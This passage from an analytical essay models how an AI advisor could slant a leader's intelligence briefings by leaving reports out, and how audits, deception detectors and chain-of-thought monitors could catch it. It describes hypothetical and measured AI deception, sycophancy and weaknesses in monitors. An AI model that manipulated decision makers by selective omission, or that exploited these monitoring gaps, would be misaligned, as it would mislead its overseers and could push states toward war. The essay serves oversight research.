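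A rerun is a good test for flattery, but it could miss an advisor that pushes for war whatever the leader says, because its briefings would be equally alarming in both runs. To find that kind of bias, the auditor has to compare the briefings with the reports the advisor left out.

### How long an audit would take

In the worked example, no attack is coming. In a mixed round, where the advisor has both an alarming and a reassuring report, a slanted advisor always shows the alarming one, while an impartial advisor shows it half the time. Each mixed round therefore doubles the odds that the advisor is slanted. An auditor who began with even odds would pass 100 to 1 after seven mixed rounds, when the odds reach 128 to 1. This takes about 14 rounds in total on average, and there is a 96% chance that it takes no more than 22.

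A second auditor might see only the briefings but know, perhaps from a clerk's count, that 40% of all incoming reports were alarming. Of the items the advisor passes on, 64% are alarming, and the auditor would need about 39 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1 that this is not chance. An auditor who didn't know the overall rate would need nearly four years of daily briefings to be as sure, because honest briefings before a real attack would look almost the same.

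| Who is checking | What they know | Average rounds to reach 100 to 1 | Trusting leader's estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with all the reports | What the advisor showed and what it left out | About 14 | 55% |
| Auditor with a count | What the advisor showed, and that 40% of reports were alarming | About 39 | 95% |
| Reader of the briefings alone | Only what the advisor showed | About 1,360 | Almost 100% |

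The trusting leader passes 80% after about 24 rounds and 90% after about 32, so the auditor with all the reports will usually be in time, but the one with only a count will usually be too late. The first auditor doesn't need to know whether an attack is coming, because mixed rounds are equally common and mean the same thing either way. This is a great advantage over the wartime targets, who had to work out the enemy's real plan before they could recognise the false one.

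A larger pool of reports speeds up both the deception and its detection. With ten reports a round, the leader becomes 90% convinced in about nine rounds, while the auditor who sees all the reports needs only about five to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the advisor is selecting them. An impartial advisor would be unlikely to show an alarming report round after round when only four of the ten were alarming.

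These results depend on the auditor's starting odds. Even odds are a very suspicious starting point for a system that passed its tests. If the auditor instead starts by putting the chance of slant at 1%, reaching 100 to 1 takes about 28 rounds with all the reports and about 79 with only a count. Even with all the reports, the auditor gets there after the leader has passed 80%.

It is also hard to know how an honest advisor would choose. The example assumes that it picks reports at random, but no good briefer does. Bombers leaving their base are more newsworthy than bombers sitting on it, so an honest briefer will lead with alarming items more than half the time. If such a briefer chose the alarming report in three mixed rounds out of four, each mixed round would raise the odds of slant by only a third. The auditor would then need about 33 rounds, and its suspicion would grow no faster than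 the leader's fear. Governments could prepare for this by having experienced human briefers select from the same reports for a few weeks, so that the auditor could compare the advisor's choices with theirs instead of with chance.

If the leader is willing to act at 30%, no audit would be quick enough. The trusting leader reaches 30% after about five rounds, and by then the auditor with all the reports, having started at even odds, would have odds of only about 5 to 1.

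### Software that looks for omissions

Nobody could read everything an intelligence service collects, so much of the checking would have to be automatic. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that compares a text with the facts its author had. The system uses language models to split the source material into single facts and weight each from 1 to 3 by its importance to the task. For each fact, it then scores the text on leaving out or burying information, distorting or inventing it, shifting to a safer subject, and using vague wording. The weighted average of these scores is the text's deception score.

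Cai and colleagues tried this on 600 scenarios in which a model was under pressure to mislead, such as a financial adviser with a reason to misstate a risk. Two experts labelled each response as deceptive or honest and agreed closely. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. DECOR reached 0.935 with GPT-4o as the checker and 0.974 with Claude Opus 4.6, the best of fifteen models. Simply asking GPT-4o whether a response was deceptive reached 0.899, and the best rival method reached 0.931, so the improvement was small.

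On 47 conversations with several turns, DECOR scored only 0.654, though this was better than the other methods, some of which did worse than guessing. The sample was small, and the conversations concerned topics such as telephone fraud and emotional manipulation. In the 600 scenarios, DECOR could compare the response with background facts that the model had received, whereas in the conversations it took its facts from what the two sides said. The difference is like that between an auditor who has all the reports and a reader who has only the briefings, though long conversations may be harder to judge for other reasons too.

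An AUROC is the probability that a checker rates a random deceptive text as more suspicious than a random honest one, not the share of texts it judges correctly. Suppose that the ratings of honest and deceptive texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the government sets the threshold to flag 5% of honest briefings. A checker with an AUROC of 0.935 would then catch about 69% of slanted briefings, and one with an AUROC of 0.654 would catch about 14%. If ten briefings out of a thousand were slanted, the better checker would flag about seven of them, along with about 50 honest ones.

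Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag. If an advisor slanted every briefing, the evidence against it would reach 100 to 1 after about three briefings with the better checker and about 80 with the worse one. These estimates are too optimistic because they assume that the checker's mistakes on different days are unrelated. A checker that misreads a certain kind of phrase today will probably misread it tomorrow.

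DECOR is designed to detect omissions, but its test results are weaker evidence that it can do so than they first appear. Cai and colleagues removed each of the four scores in turn, using several OpenAI models as checkers, and performance fell most without the score for distorted and invented facts. The scenarios probably contained many plain falsehoods, which are easier to spot than an omission such as a missing photograph. Nobody yet knows how well DECOR would do on intelligence summaries in which every sentence is true.

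The checker is also a language model. Under Jones's Lemma, it counts as an extra channel only if it does not share the advisor's tendencies. A checker that would also leave out bombers returning to base will not detect the omission.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor could search it for a passage in which the advisor decides to frighten the leader, but this might not reveal the advisor's motive. The written reasoning might not reflect what produced the answer, and even if it does, the person or program checking it might misread it.

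*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two studies to show why faithfulness and monitorability are separate questions. In the first, models looked for security flaws in computer code. Li and colleagues found some evidence that the main model's written reasoning was connected to its answers. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

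The researchers then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the main model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. The jury labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It matched the human label 42% of the time, while always saying "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. It recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses from three different models. When told to require quoted evidence for every step, it accepted almost nothing. This resembles Heuer's alert analyst, whose suspicion replaced one kind of mistake with another. An independent human expert given the same materials agreed moderately well with the first human judge, so the task was possible. These were errors in technical reasoning, though, and the jury might do better at spotting an attempt to mislead.

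The second study examined behaviour closer to sycophancy. The researchers asked models factual questions with and without a hint from a supposed authority, and a monitor had to tell which answers had changed. It succeeded on a small set of cases, but a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the written reasoning did not clearly help. The researchers also analysed the model's internal workings in seven ways and failed to find a single compact mechanism behind the behaviour. An auditor of briefings may therefore do better to start by comparing answers across reruns than by reading the reasoning.

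*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses hard physics questions to test whether a monitor can tell that a written argument fails, whether or not its conclusion looks acceptable. It argues that researchers should measure what such monitoring can do before anyone relies on it. More hopefully, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. If that holds, the written reasoning of the most capable advisors may be better evidence of how they reached an answer, but a monitor would still have to understand it.

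A government that wants to monitor an AI advisor's reasoning should ask its supplier for the original text. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove the hesitations and changes of mind that a monitor needs, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that monitoring becomes less reliable when developers train a model against the monitor. Developers should therefore keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

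Even complete and honest reasoning might not reveal an advisor's motive. It might include the thought that the leader is worried about the rival's bombers, so the briefing should begin with them. A conscientious human briefer could think the same thing, and so could a flatterer or a system whose goal was war.

### Who looks, and when

These checks help only if someone carries them out before the leader acts. An audit at the end of each month would come after the trusting leader had passed 80%. In a three-day crisis, there may be too few briefings for any of the calculations above to support a firm conclusion, and the staff who could check the briefings will be busy with the crisis.

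A clerk or a separate program could print at the foot of each briefing how many reports had arrived and how many were alarming. This safeguard is simpler because it doesn't require anyone to prove bias. In the worked example, a leader who used this count would learn from both reports each round and move toward the truth twice as fast as with an impartial advisor that showed only one. The advisor must not do the counting. Real reports are also harder to sort into alarming and reassuring than those in the example, and whoever sorts them brings their own preconceptions.

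The auditor must also have permission to read what the advisor read. Whaley was studying old battles and never had to use his top-secret clearance for his book. An auditor of a nuclear state's daily briefings would need access to almost everything its intelligence services collect. Few people have that access, and most of them work for the agencies that produced the reports and may share the leader's suspicions of the rival.

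A leader who agrees with the briefings has no reason to order an audit. Heuer notes that decision makers often resist thinking about deception because it casts doubt on all their evidence and makes it harder to reach any conclusion. People who become suspicious don't always stop listening. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Like Allan Brooks, he eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling into delusion. In studies they cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it and even liked it. The audit therefore needs to be routine, and its results should go to somebody besides the leader.

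An audit that finds a slant will probably not reveal its cause. Cai and colleagues do not try to measure intent because nobody has a reliable way to tell from a model's text whether it knowingly chose to deceive. Flattery is also common. Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements that found sycophantic response rates of 50–70% across several leading models. Suppose that 30 of every 100 advisors flatter their leaders by confirming a fear, and one plays on the same fear to steer its leader toward war. If a test catches all 31, 30 of them will be ordinary flatterers.

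A government should stop relying on an advisor that slants its advice, whether the system is flattering its user or pursuing an aim of its own. The cause matters more in deciding what to do afterwards. A supplier may be able to retrain a system that flatters, but a system pursuing its own aim would be a reason to examine every other system built on the same model.

Wrongly flagging an honest advisor also does harm. Suppose an attack is coming and an honest advisor reports impartially for 32 rounds. A leader who trusts the advisor would raise the estimated chance of attack from 20% to 77%. A leader who thinks the advisor is as likely to be slanted as honest would raise it only to about 21%. An audit that flags honest briefings too often could therefore lead a government to disregard a true warning. It might flag them most often just before an attack, when honest briefings are most alarming.

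An auditor with all the reports can limit this damage, because clearing an impartial advisor is usually quicker than catching a slanted one. In the worked example, the slanted advisor never shows a reassuring report when it has an alarming one, so an advisor that does this even once doesn't have that kind of slant. An impartial advisor does it after about four rounds on average, and has less than a 1% chance of never doing it in seven mixed rounds. A real advisor could be partly slanted, so one reassuring report would not fully clear it. But regular audits could give a leader reason to believe an honest advisor's warning as well as to doubt a slanted one's.
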